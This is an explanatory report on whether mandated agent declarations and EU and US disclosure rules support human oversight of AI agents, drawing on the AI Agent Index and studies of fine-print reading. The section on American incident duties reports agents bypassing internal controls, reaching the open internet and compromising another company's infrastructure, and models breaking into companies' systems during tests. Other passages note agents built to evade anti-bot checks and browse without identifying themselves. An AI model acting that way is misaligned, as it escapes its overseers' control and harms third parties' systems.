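# Can mandated disclosure support meaningful human oversight of autonomous AI agents?

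## What would an agent's declaration have to do to support oversight?

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to someone who is about to make a decision. Lenders must tell borrowers the interest rate, doctors must describe the risks of an operation, and companies that sell shares to the public must publish their accounts. Lawmakers have begun to apply the same technique to AI agents, which are software systems that book, buy, pay and write on behalf of people and organisations. They hope that someone who knows what an agent is, whom it acts for and what its limits are will be able to stop it when it goes wrong. But a good deal has to happen between a company writing such a statement and a person acting on it.

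### Agents and their permissions

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little human involvement in each step. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's AI Act does not define the term. They characterise agents by function: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, uses outside software such as databases or web browsers, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. For example, a customer-service agent looks up an order and pays a refund, and an accounting agent reads an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and triggers the payment. A person has time to ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but once an agent has paid a bad invoice, it is too late to stop the payment.

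An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The provider is the company that develops the agent and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. A counterparty is a person or business that the agent deals with on its principal's behalf, such as a shop. One company can fill more than one of these roles. An overseer is anyone who can stop, correct or reverse an agent's action, and may be a user, a deployer, a counterparty or a regulator.

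An agent can act only through the access that someone gives it. A company may open an account for the agent on its own systems, or a user may let the agent work through hers. Very often this access is a token, a piece of data that the agent sends with each request instead of a password and that allows it to use some functions but not others. OAuth is a standard for issuing such tokens. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe OAuth as the primary method of authorisation in one widely used protocol that connects agents to tools. Payment tokens can be narrower still. The documentation for Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment* describes a token that has a maximum amount and an expiry time and works for only one named merchant and one checkout session.

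Authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do, as distinct from what the agent is able to do. For example, a user may tell an agent to spend no more than $500 but give it a card with a $5,000 limit, so the agent is able to spend more than it is authorized to. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states that "capability is not authority". The word "limits" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean actions the agent is not permitted to take or tasks it cannot do reliably.

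*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a case that shows how much those two senses can differ. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with permission to stock goods and set prices. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who prompted it, and once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had the authority to set prices but not the ability to set them sensibly, and a list of its permissions would not have warned anyone of that.

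### What a declaration can contain, and who could use it

An agent declaration states an agent's identity, principal, authority and limits in a form that people or software can read. The case for requiring one is the usual case for mandated disclosure. In *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) find that lawmakers typically require it where one side knows more than the other and their interests diverge. For example, a car dealer knows more about a car's safety than the buyer does and cares less about it. Requiring the dealer to publish the facts should let the buyer choose as well as if she had already known them.

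With agents, four kinds of facts are missing. The simplest is that the agent is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a minimum version of this disclosure, in which a conversational system answers explicitly whenever a user asks whether it is human. That lets a person ask for a human instead, but a shop that learns its customer is software still can't tell whether the order is a mistake.

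A declaration may also name the principal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that under agency law, the rules on those who act for others, a contract binds the principal and the third party when an authorised agent discloses its principal. The third party can then judge whether the principal is able to pay or deliver. If the agent does not disclose its principal, the third party may treat the agent itself as the principal, which is little help if the agent is software with no money of its own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms should presumptively let an agent do whatever its user may do, and that the agent in return should identify itself and the person it acts for.

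According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a business that accepts an unregistered customer's agent does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, how far that authority goes, or whether today's agent is the one the customer set up. A declaration that only names the customer would not establish the agent's authority, because a real and solvent customer may never have agreed to the purchase.

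The list of what the agent cannot do reliably is the hardest of the four parts to write well. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman separate information that outsiders can verify, such as a car's fuel economy, from information they cannot, such as a doctor's sincere opinion that a patient suits a clinical trial. A spending limit can be verified, because an auditor can compare it with the principal's instructions. A statement that an agent is poor at comparing warranties falls between the two, because someone has to run the agent on many warranties and decide what counts as an error. The offer to put on a blazer also suggests that an agent can't be relied on to write the list itself.

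Each reader has different decisions to make with this information.

| Reader | Decisions open to the reader | Most useful content |
|---|---|---|
| User | Hand over a task or keep it; approve or cancel a step | Tasks the agent cannot do reliably |
| Deployer | Choose which tools and budgets to grant; suspend the agent | Tasks it cannot do reliably, and the tests behind that judgement |
| Counterparty | Accept, query or refuse an order | Principal and authority |
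| Regulator | Investigate, order changes, take the agent off the market | All of it, with records of what the agent did |

A single text will serve these people badly because they already know different things. A user who set the $500 limit herself gains little from reading it again, whereas the shop has no other way of knowing it. The deployer depends on companies further up the chain for information, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing knowledge gaps between model developers, the firms that build systems on their models and the organisations that use those systems. The counterparty probably knows least of all, yet has only a modest legal reason to look. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, as Riedl and Desai describe it, a third party need not verify an agent's authority if the principal has given signs that the agent has it, and the principal bears the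 risk of a mistake. A declared limit might change that, since a shop that has received the limit would struggle to argue that the agent appeared to have authority to exceed it.

Technical work on the counterparty's problem has also started late. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action. Their planned project concentrates on agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources, such as the stranger's agent that places an order with the shop, for possible later work.

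### The chain from statement to outcome

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer learns of a wrong action in time, can change the outcome, and measurably does so. This definition combines two accounts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) treats "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and sets four conditions for the overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone who can only observe, or whose stop button does not work, does not meet these conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe.

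A declaration can supply only one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for oversight, which is knowledge, and only some of it. A clerk could learn from a declaration that an agent may spend $500, but would still need a button to hold the order and time to think about it.

A declaration can change an outcome through its reader only if it is true and the reader notices it, understands it and how it applies to the case at hand, is able to act in time, and does so. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* divides the reader's part into finer stages for computer security warnings. It shows how early the process can fail by citing an eye-tracking study in which most users of secure websites never tried to look for the browser's lock icon. Habituation, the fall in attention to a notice as it is repeated, makes such failures more likely over time.

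How soon a declaration must arrive depends on who reads it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers adjust or retrain a system, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A shop must act before it ships the parcel, while a regulator who acts on three months of records may still prevent many later errors.

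Because each link matters only if the ones before it held, their probabilities multiply:

P(outcome changes) = P(true) × P(noticed, given true) × P(understood, given noticed) × P(acted on in time, given understood)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shopping agent may spend up to $500 at shops its principal has approved. It sends one of those shops an order for $640 with a declaration of its authority, and a clerk could hold the order and contact the customer. Suppose the declaration gives the correct limit with probability 0.9. The clerk notices a correct declaration with probability 0.3, understands it if they notice it with probability 0.5, and stops the order in time if they understand it with probability 0.5. Out of 1,000 such orders, 900 would arrive with a correct declaration. The clerk would notice 270 of those declarations, understand 135, and stop about 68 orders, so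 the declaration would change the outcome about 7% of the time.

None of the four numbers looks hopeless by itself, so the result is easy to miss. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) bases part of its general case against mandated disclosure on this sort of accumulation.

An improvement of a given size helps most at the weakest link, because the four probabilities are multiplied, although it may also be hardest to make there. Noticing is the weakest, and raising it by ten percentage points, from 0.3 to 0.4, increases the share of bad orders stopped to 9%. The same improvement in understanding or in action increases it to 8.1%, and making every declaration true increases it only to 7.5%. Even a clerk who noticed every declaration would stop only 22.5% of the bad orders. For four equally strong links to give a 50% chance of stopping a bad order, each would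 have to hold about 84% of the time.

The arithmetic overstates the value of disclosure in two ways. First, it assumes a designer can change one link without affecting the others, but a clerk who has to click past a notice on every order may see more notices and think less about each. Second, it treats a false declaration as useless, when it can also mislead. A clerk who reads a false statement that the agent may spend $1,000 will approve the $640 order with more confidence than one who read nothing, so truth is worth more than its small gain in the example suggests.

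A clerk who holds every order from every agent will catch all the overspending but also make the agents pointless. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) argue that a disclosure system has effects when it changes what people do, but is effective only when those changes significantly advance the policy's purpose.

Software can enforce an agent's spending limit even if nobody reads the declaration. If the principal's payment service issues a token with a maximum of $500, a shop's attempt to charge $640 fails. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version, a public registry in which a counterparty's software looks up what a particular agent may do, for example commit its principal to obligations of up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A transaction outside that scope would fail to verify. Software can also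 check this information in a delegation credential, a signed digital record of who authorised an agent, for what and until when.

The spending limit no longer depends on a person noticing, understanding and acting in time. It still depends on the figure in the token being the one the principal chose. If the probability of that is 0.9 and the agent has no other way to pay, the limit stops 90% of the overspending instead of 7%. For the same reason, Cranor advises preferring software that removes a hazard to a warning about it, wherever the software can identify the hazard accurately.

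That condition is restrictive, because a payment system can detect that $640 is more than $500 but can't judge whether a $480 coffee machine is the one the customer wanted. Even the spending limit may not cap total spending. Each token described in Agentic Commerce covers one purchase from one merchant, so an agent with five $500 tokens could spend $2,500 unless something keeps a running total. A person still has to notice errors of judgement within the permitted range, and for those errors the whole chain applies again.

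### Disclosure that works without a reader

Disclosure can also work by changing the discloser's behaviour. Fung and colleagues describe a cycle in which a rule produces new information, users act on it, and the disclosing organisation notices their response and changes its conduct. Sometimes the organisation acts before users respond. American manufacturers, who had to publish their toxic emissions figures and expected people to look at them, promised drastic cuts in pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out.

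Loewenstein and colleagues describe a related "telltale heart effect", named after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. Firms may improve their products because they overestimate how closely the public reads their disclosures, or because they feel guilty about what they must reveal. Loewenstein and colleagues leave open whether the effect lasts once firms discover that few people read the disclosures.

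For agents, this route could begin before publication. A deployer that must declare a spending limit has to choose one, and may discover that nobody had set one. A provider that must list the tasks its agent does badly has a reason to test for them, and perhaps to fix the most embarrassing before publishing the list. But a provider could more easily draft its limits so vaguely that no conduct would contradict them. Fung and colleagues report similar evasion by some polluters, which switched to unlisted chemicals or changed only their estimation methods.

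The two routes also have different effects. If a deployer lowers an agent's budget because it has to publish the figure, a bad purchase becomes less likely or less costly, which is useful even if nobody reads the declaration. But the lower budget doesn't alert an overseer when the agent places a wrong order, so somebody still has to be in a position to catch it.

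## What must agents and their makers disclose now?

The European Union already requires one part of an agent declaration, the statement that the agent is an AI. *Article 50* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has imposed this duty since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Article 50 does not require disclosure of the agent's principal, authority or limits.

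### What the Commission adds for agents

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain more detail on agents. They came out on 20 July, less than two weeks before the article began to apply. In April, Nannini and colleagues had reported that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

The Commission sets four conditions for the duty. The system must be an AI system, it must be capable of a two-way exchange, the exchange must be direct, and the other party must be human. An agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence, negotiates contracts or buys things meets these conditions whenever it deals with a person. That person may be an employee acting for a company or the user who instructed the agent.

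The Commission says in paragraph 31 that such an agent must disclose its artificial nature and the person on whose behalf it acts. A provider often can't know in advance whether an agent will deal with a person, since the same agent may fill in a web form and then write to a hotel manager. The Commission therefore wants providers to build the disclosure into the agent's architecture and to instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

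A user who set up the agent herself learns little from being told again that it is an AI. The notice could be more useful when the agent relies on another AI system's output, which the Commission includes among the key steps. Without the notice, she might mistake a supplier's automated reply for a promise from an employee.

Naming the principal is a bigger addition. Article 50(1) binds the provider, but the provider of a shopping agent doesn't know whom the agent will be buying for. The provider can only provide a field for the name and rely on the user or deployer to fill it in correctly. The Commission mentions verifiable identification only as one example of a suitable technique, so a clerk may receive a customer's name without proof that the customer sent the agent.

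Whether a regulator could enforce this part is also uncertain. The Commission states that its Guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. If a provider's agent always announces that it is an AI but never says whom it works for, the provider could argue that it has met the article's wording. The Commission could reply that the duty exists to let people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust the system, which is hard without knowing who is behind it. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the provider may prefer to add the name and avoid a dispute.

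The Commission's guidance on Article 50(1) does not require an agent to state the scope or limits of its authority. Paragraph 31 uses the phrase "delegation of authority", but as a reason for naming the principal. A footnote adds that the EU's digital identity wallets, which store certified electronic credentials, can attest an agent's "authorisations", but no agent has to use one. An agent with a $500 spending limit could therefore comply fully with the Guidelines without disclosing that limit.

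The Commission also excludes calls between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. If a shopping agent negotiates with a shop's sales agent, neither has to identify itself to the other under Article 50(1). The exclusion fits the article's purpose of protecting people from deception and misplaced trust, but the duty will cover a smaller share of transactions as more businesses use their own agents to deal with customers.

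Even a human clerk is not always covered. If the $640 order from an agent with a $500 limit arrives through an ordinary checkout page and the clerk finds it in a queue, there has been no two-way exchange, and Article 50(1) probably does not apply. If the agent emails the clerk to ask about delivery, it does apply, and the clerk should learn that the email comes from an AI and, on the Commission's reading, which customer the AI acts for. Nobody has to tell the clerk about the $500 limit in either case.

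### What counts as a notice

The Commission has tried to rule out the kinds of disclosure that people are most likely to miss. A notice that appears only in terms and conditions is insufficient because, the Commission notes, terms of use "are often not read by users". It also rejects a general banner such as "Services on this website use AI", the bare word "assistant", and a purely technical statement that the system uses LLMs (large language models). Acceptable notices include an opening message from a chatbot, a label at the top of an agent's email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. The person must get the information no later than the first interaction.

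A machine-readable mark that the user can't see is also insufficient on its own under Article 50(1). This is reasonable for a rule about informing people, but it means that a declaration that a shop's software could check against an order doesn't count toward compliance. A provider that wants to inform both the user and the software has to supply the information once in a visible form and once in a machine-readable one.

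The Commission's advice on repeating notices is hard to reconcile. It considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, and it warns providers that people can stop noticing notices they see too often ("banner blindness"). Yet it expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, and where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. It also wants agents to identify themselves at key steps. An agent that asks for thirty approvals a day could show its user thirty notices, and the Commission leaves the provider to decide whether that is too many.

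Information counts as clear if it is noticeable and easy to understand, and as distinguishable if people can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. The Commission does not ask providers to measure whether anyone notices or understands it, so a provider can make that judgement without testing the information on users. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They may later disagree with the provider, either on their own initiative or after a complaint.

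The Commission would limit the exception for obvious cases to situations where an average member of the audience has almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. Its examples include coding assistants available only to professional developers and internal assistants for trained staff in departments such as procurement. The loss to oversight is small, since the staff who supervise a company's invoice agent already know it is software. It would help them more to know how often the agent misreads an invoice, but Article 50 would not require that disclosure even without the exception.

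### What deployers of high-risk systems will learn

Other parts of the AI Act do require providers to describe what a system does badly, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses (Annex III) and certain AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). Nannini and colleagues classify agents that screen job applications or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Customer-service, coding and sales agents normally face only the transparency duties of Article 50 and any other laws that apply to their work. The same is presumably true of an ordinary shopping agent.

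The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. For a recruitment agent, this might mean telling the employer how often the agent rejects qualified candidates, and that it does worse on CVs with career breaks.

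All of this concerns what the agent cannot do reliably. Apart from the intended purpose, the instructions include much less about what the agent is not permitted to do. This is partly unavoidable, because the deployer chooses the agent's budget and permissions after the provider has written the instructions. But the article doesn't require the deployer to disclose those choices to the people who deal with the agent.

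Article 14 deals with the overseer's ability to act on this information. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, disregard, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue about how much control a given system needs.

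*Article 26* places duties on the deployer, the intended reader of the instructions. The deployer must take measures to ensure that it uses the system as instructed, monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, support and authority. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Unlike a consumer, who can ignore the small print without breaking any law, an employer that leaves the instructions unread will find it difficult to comply with Article 26. However, the employee who watches the recruitment agent may still never read them.

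People affected by these systems learn less than deployers do. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them that they are subject to it. A rejected job applicant would therefore know that the employer used a high-risk AI system, but Article 26 does not entitle her to the accuracy figures the employer received.

Information disclosed about an agent, such as its error rate, could also be correct at launch but become wrong later. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover changes that the provider had planned when the system was first assessed, but an agent's behaviour may shift in unplanned ways as it accumulates memory or adapts to the results of its actions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

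None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Lawmakers delayed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will assess and supervise these systems.

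The amendment also spares many older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Articles 13, 14 and 26 until its design changed significantly. For products whose underlying AI models are replaced often, much depends on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

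The same law softened the duty on AI literacy, which affects whether overseers can understand what they read. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they must take measures to support its development.

Together, these rules cover the parts of an agent declaration very unevenly, and authority hardly appears in them at all.

| Part of the declaration | Article 50(1) | Commission's guidance on Article 50(1) | Articles 13 and 26 (high-risk systems only) |
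|---|---|---|---|
| That the agent is an AI | Required, to people it interacts with | Explains the form of the notice | Required, to affected workers and people subject to decisions |
| Principal | Not mentioned | Agent should name it | Not expressly required |
| Authority | Not mentioned | Not required | Only the intended purpose |
| Tasks it cannot do reliably | Not mentioned | Not required | Required, to the deployer |
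| Status | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Non-binding | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### American duties to report incidents

The United States has no equivalent general framework, and its existing federal duties mostly concern events that have already happened. In their September Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no federal law aimed specifically at the developers of highly capable AI, and no broad duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it has caused concrete harm.

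The question became urgent in July, when OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear obligation to tell the public unless the episode involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under an industry reporting rule.

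Several general laws require companies to disclose some of the incidents an agent might cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. This rule might well apply if an agent opened a large retailer's customer database to attackers, but it would not apply if an agent overspent by $140. All fifty states also require companies to notify people after breaches of certain personal data. These notices can help people limit the damage, but they arrive too late to stop the agent.

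A new California law applies at an earlier stage. According to Merken and Scarcella, it requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone develop bioweapons, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These disclosures could help a regulator decide which company to investigate, but they are of little use to a shop or an employer that needs to know what a particular agent may do with a particular account.

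The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. This power might help keep agent declarations accurate if companies began to publish them, though it does not require companies to publish any. A bill introduced in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, but it has not become law.

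### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, provides the best evidence on disclosure in practice. It surveys 30 prominent general-purpose agents. Seven experts filled in 45 fields of information about each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and other public material, and a second person checked every entry. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries about their products, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The data describe the market on 31 December 2025, seven months before Article 50 began to apply, so they show what companies chose to disclose rather than how well they comply with the new rule.

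For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Companies that sell agent-building platforms to businesses generally leave this disclosure to their customers. Since August, Article 50(1) has put the duty on the provider. However, a customer that develops an agent on such a platform and puts it into service under its own name may legally be the provider.

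Agents often don't identify themselves to websites either. A browser normally sends each site a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the software. Only seven of the 30 agents came with stable strings and published ranges of internet addresses that a site could use to recognise them. Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

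Some agents don't identify themselves because their makers have made a commercial choice. Browser Use, a company whose agent operates websites, advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching content for a user works just like a human assistant, and should not have to obey the instructions that websites leave for automated crawlers. Amazon evidently wanted to know when its visitor was an agent, but Article 50(1) would not have helped much, because the agent was mostly dealing with Amazon's software rather than with people.

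Information about what agents do badly is scarcer still. Only four of the 30 agents had system cards (developers' reports on their safety tests) that covered the agent itself as well as the underlying model. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Overall, Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of their 1,350 fields (17%), but among the fields on safety and evaluation, the figure was 135 of 240 (56%). Nine agents had published scores on capability tests, so some companies do measure and publish what their products can do.

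A model's test results are a poor substitute for an agent's, because the harmful action may come from the tools, memory and permissions that a company has added to the model. The same model might be safe when it answers questions but unsafe when it has access to a company's bank account. Even existing system cards contain only some of the information an overseer needs. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent include hallucinations, attempts to get round its safeguards, and dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. A regulator needs these results, but a user deciding whether to let the agent book her holiday would find the hallucination results somewhat relevant and the rest much less so.

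Public documentation was also least complete for some of the agents that run with the least supervision. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. The simplest chat assistants work at the lower levels and wait for the user after each set of actions. Chat products as a group lacked information in 44% of their safety fields. Browser agents, which operated at levels 4 and 5, lacked it in 60%. Business platforms, whose finished agents often start work without human involvement, lacked it in 66%. There were only five browser agents, so one or two better documents could change their percentage considerably.

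Some overseers would also have had trouble acting on better information. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four autonomous agents had none. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Users of 12 agents could not monitor their usage, or were notified only when they reached a usage cap. Article 14 would require more of a high-risk system, but most of these products are general-purpose tools that become high-risk only if someone uses them for a purpose such as recruitment.

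The survey records only what is public. A company may test an agent thoroughly and keep the results to itself, or give them to business customers under a confidentiality agreement. Instructions given only to the deployer would satisfy Article 13. The figures are therefore a better measure of what a user, a shop or an outside researcher can find out than of what a large corporate customer knows.

Yet a corporate customer may not know much either. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets companies build agents from templates through its Breeze product. It reports that an outside firm tested Breeze for security holes, but gives neither the method nor the results. The customer cannot inspect how the underlying OpenAI model behaves, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way a customer will use its agent. Each would need information that the other holds to write an accurate list of what such an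 agent does badly.

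## Do people read and understand consumer terms?

The European Commission's remark that users often do not read terms of use is, if anything, an understatement. Researchers have tracked tens of thousands of shoppers on software sellers' websites, and have invited about a thousand people to join a fictitious social network whose terms claimed a child or a kidney. In both settings, hardly anyone spent long enough on the contract to read it. Users who accept a declaration while installing an agent would encounter it in much the same way as these contracts, so these results give a rough idea of how many would read it.

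### How many shoppers open a licence

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) used browsing records instead of asking people whether they read the terms. They tracked how many of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that states what a buyer may do with the software and what the seller owes if it fails. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened it, and most of those read just a small portion.

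Some visitors to a software company's site only want a manual and have no reason to read a licence. In an earlier version of the study, with 66 companies, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) therefore defined a shopper in three ways: as someone who viewed at least two pages, viewed at least five, or began to pay. The choice of definition made little difference. Even among those who began to pay, only 6 of 3,534 (0.17%) opened the licence. The study counted anyone who spent at least one second on the licence page as a reader. The typical reader stayed about 30 seconds, but the average licence would take eight to ten minutes to read.

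The browsing records date from January 2007, and the earlier version covers only sites where buyers could complete a purchase without being shown the licence. Even so, the equivalent figure for these shoppers, between 0.001 and 0.002, is far below the clerk's 0.3 probability of noticing a correct declaration in the earlier example.

### Whether a few readers can protect the rest

Low readership might not matter if a few careful buyers led sellers to offer good terms. This is the informed-minority hypothesis, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied to contract terms in 1979. A seller who can't tell readers from non-readers must offer everyone the same contract. If enough readers would refuse a bad contract, the seller does better by offering a good one, which also benefits the non-readers.

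How many readers are enough depends on what the good terms cost. Suppose 1,000 people want a $100 program, and good terms, such as a year of free support, would cost the seller $20 per copy. Ignoring other costs, the seller earns $80,000 with good terms. With bad terms it saves the $20 but loses every reader. If there are 300 readers, it sells 700 copies and earns $70,000, so good terms pay. If there are two readers, it earns $99,800 with bad terms and has no reason to improve them. In this simple case, good terms pay only if

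share of buyers who read > cost of good terms ÷ price

which here means more than 20% of buyers.

Bakos and colleagues reach the same threshold from real prices. They found that a year of maintenance and support typically sold for about a quarter of the price of the software, and took 20% as a reasonable estimate of its cost. The required share of readers is then about 20%, or 200 times the 0.1% they observed. Their estimate is rough, but the hypothesis would still fail in this market if it were wrong by a factor of ten.

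It also assumes that readers walk away from bad terms. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that shoppers who read a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. If that is typical, even a large minority of readers would put little pressure on sellers. Shoppers also rarely relied on other people to read the terms for them. Across 148,552 visits to software sites, Bakos and colleagues found only three shoppers who had looked up information about licences on consumer review sites.

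### What people accept on a fictitious network

People may skip terms even when they don't have to look for them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 undergraduates to sign up to NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could join at once or open the privacy policy first, and 74% skipped it. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read.

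The students could not skip the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. The median was only 14 seconds, because a few students who spent longer raised the average.

The researchers had planted two clauses in those terms. One allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of participants missed them. ScienceBlog described this figure as the share who agreed to the clauses "without raising any concerns", but 98% cannot have agreed, since 7% of the students declined the terms. The figure seems to be the share who did not mention the clauses when the researchers later asked about their concerns.

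The follow-up study, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), certainly used that method. It recruited 500 Americans aged 50 or over and replaced the clause about giving up a child with one about giving up a kidney within six months of signing up. In this group, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, a slightly higher share than among the students. Participants spent an average of 81 seconds on the terms, with a median of 32, and 83.4% accepted them. When an open question then asked participants about any concerns, only four of the 500 mentioned the kidney.

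Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch infer that the other 496 probably did not notice the clause. Some may have noticed it but thought it was a joke, or not bothered to type an answer. Of the 83 people who rejected the terms, at least 79 did not mention the kidney. But people who rejected the terms had spent no longer on them than people who accepted, so careful reading probably does not explain most of the refusals. The reading times are stronger evidence, because nobody can read 4,741 words in half a minute.

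People's own accounts of their reading are much less reliable. In a companion survey, the older adults reported spending 12 or 13 minutes on the terms of well-known services when they signed up. A provider that wants to know whether users read its agent's declaration should time or test them, because users who are asked will report much more reading than they did.

### Easier to find, or easier to read

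One common remedy is to make the contract more prominent. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, recommended in 2009 that online software sellers make buyers click "I agree" next to the text of the licence. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), tested the idea using the browsing records of 47,399 households that visited 81 software retailers. She compared sites that required buyers to click "I agree" beside a link to the licence with sites that left buyers to find the link themselves.

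Requiring shoppers to agree to the licence raised readership by an average of 0.36 percentage points, or about one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. Three of the 205 buyers who had reached the checkout and had to agree opened the licence, and this was the group most likely to read it. Three other companies showed the full text in a box on the checkout page, where visitors typically spent about a minute, including the time they needed to enter their personal and payment details.

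The companies chose their own designs, so the small difference might reflect the kind of customers each one attracted. When Marotta-Wurgler controlled for features of the company, product and shopper, the effect became slightly negative under her broader definitions of a shopper and was statistically insignificant among those who began to pay. Poor access was evidently not why people left the terms unread.

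Difficult text is a more plausible obstacle. Social Media Lab's *I Have Read and Agreed to the Terms…* (2024) found that the terms and privacy policies of all nine social media platforms it examined required college-level reading, including those of TikTok and Snapchat, which are popular with teenagers. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether simplifying the text helps.

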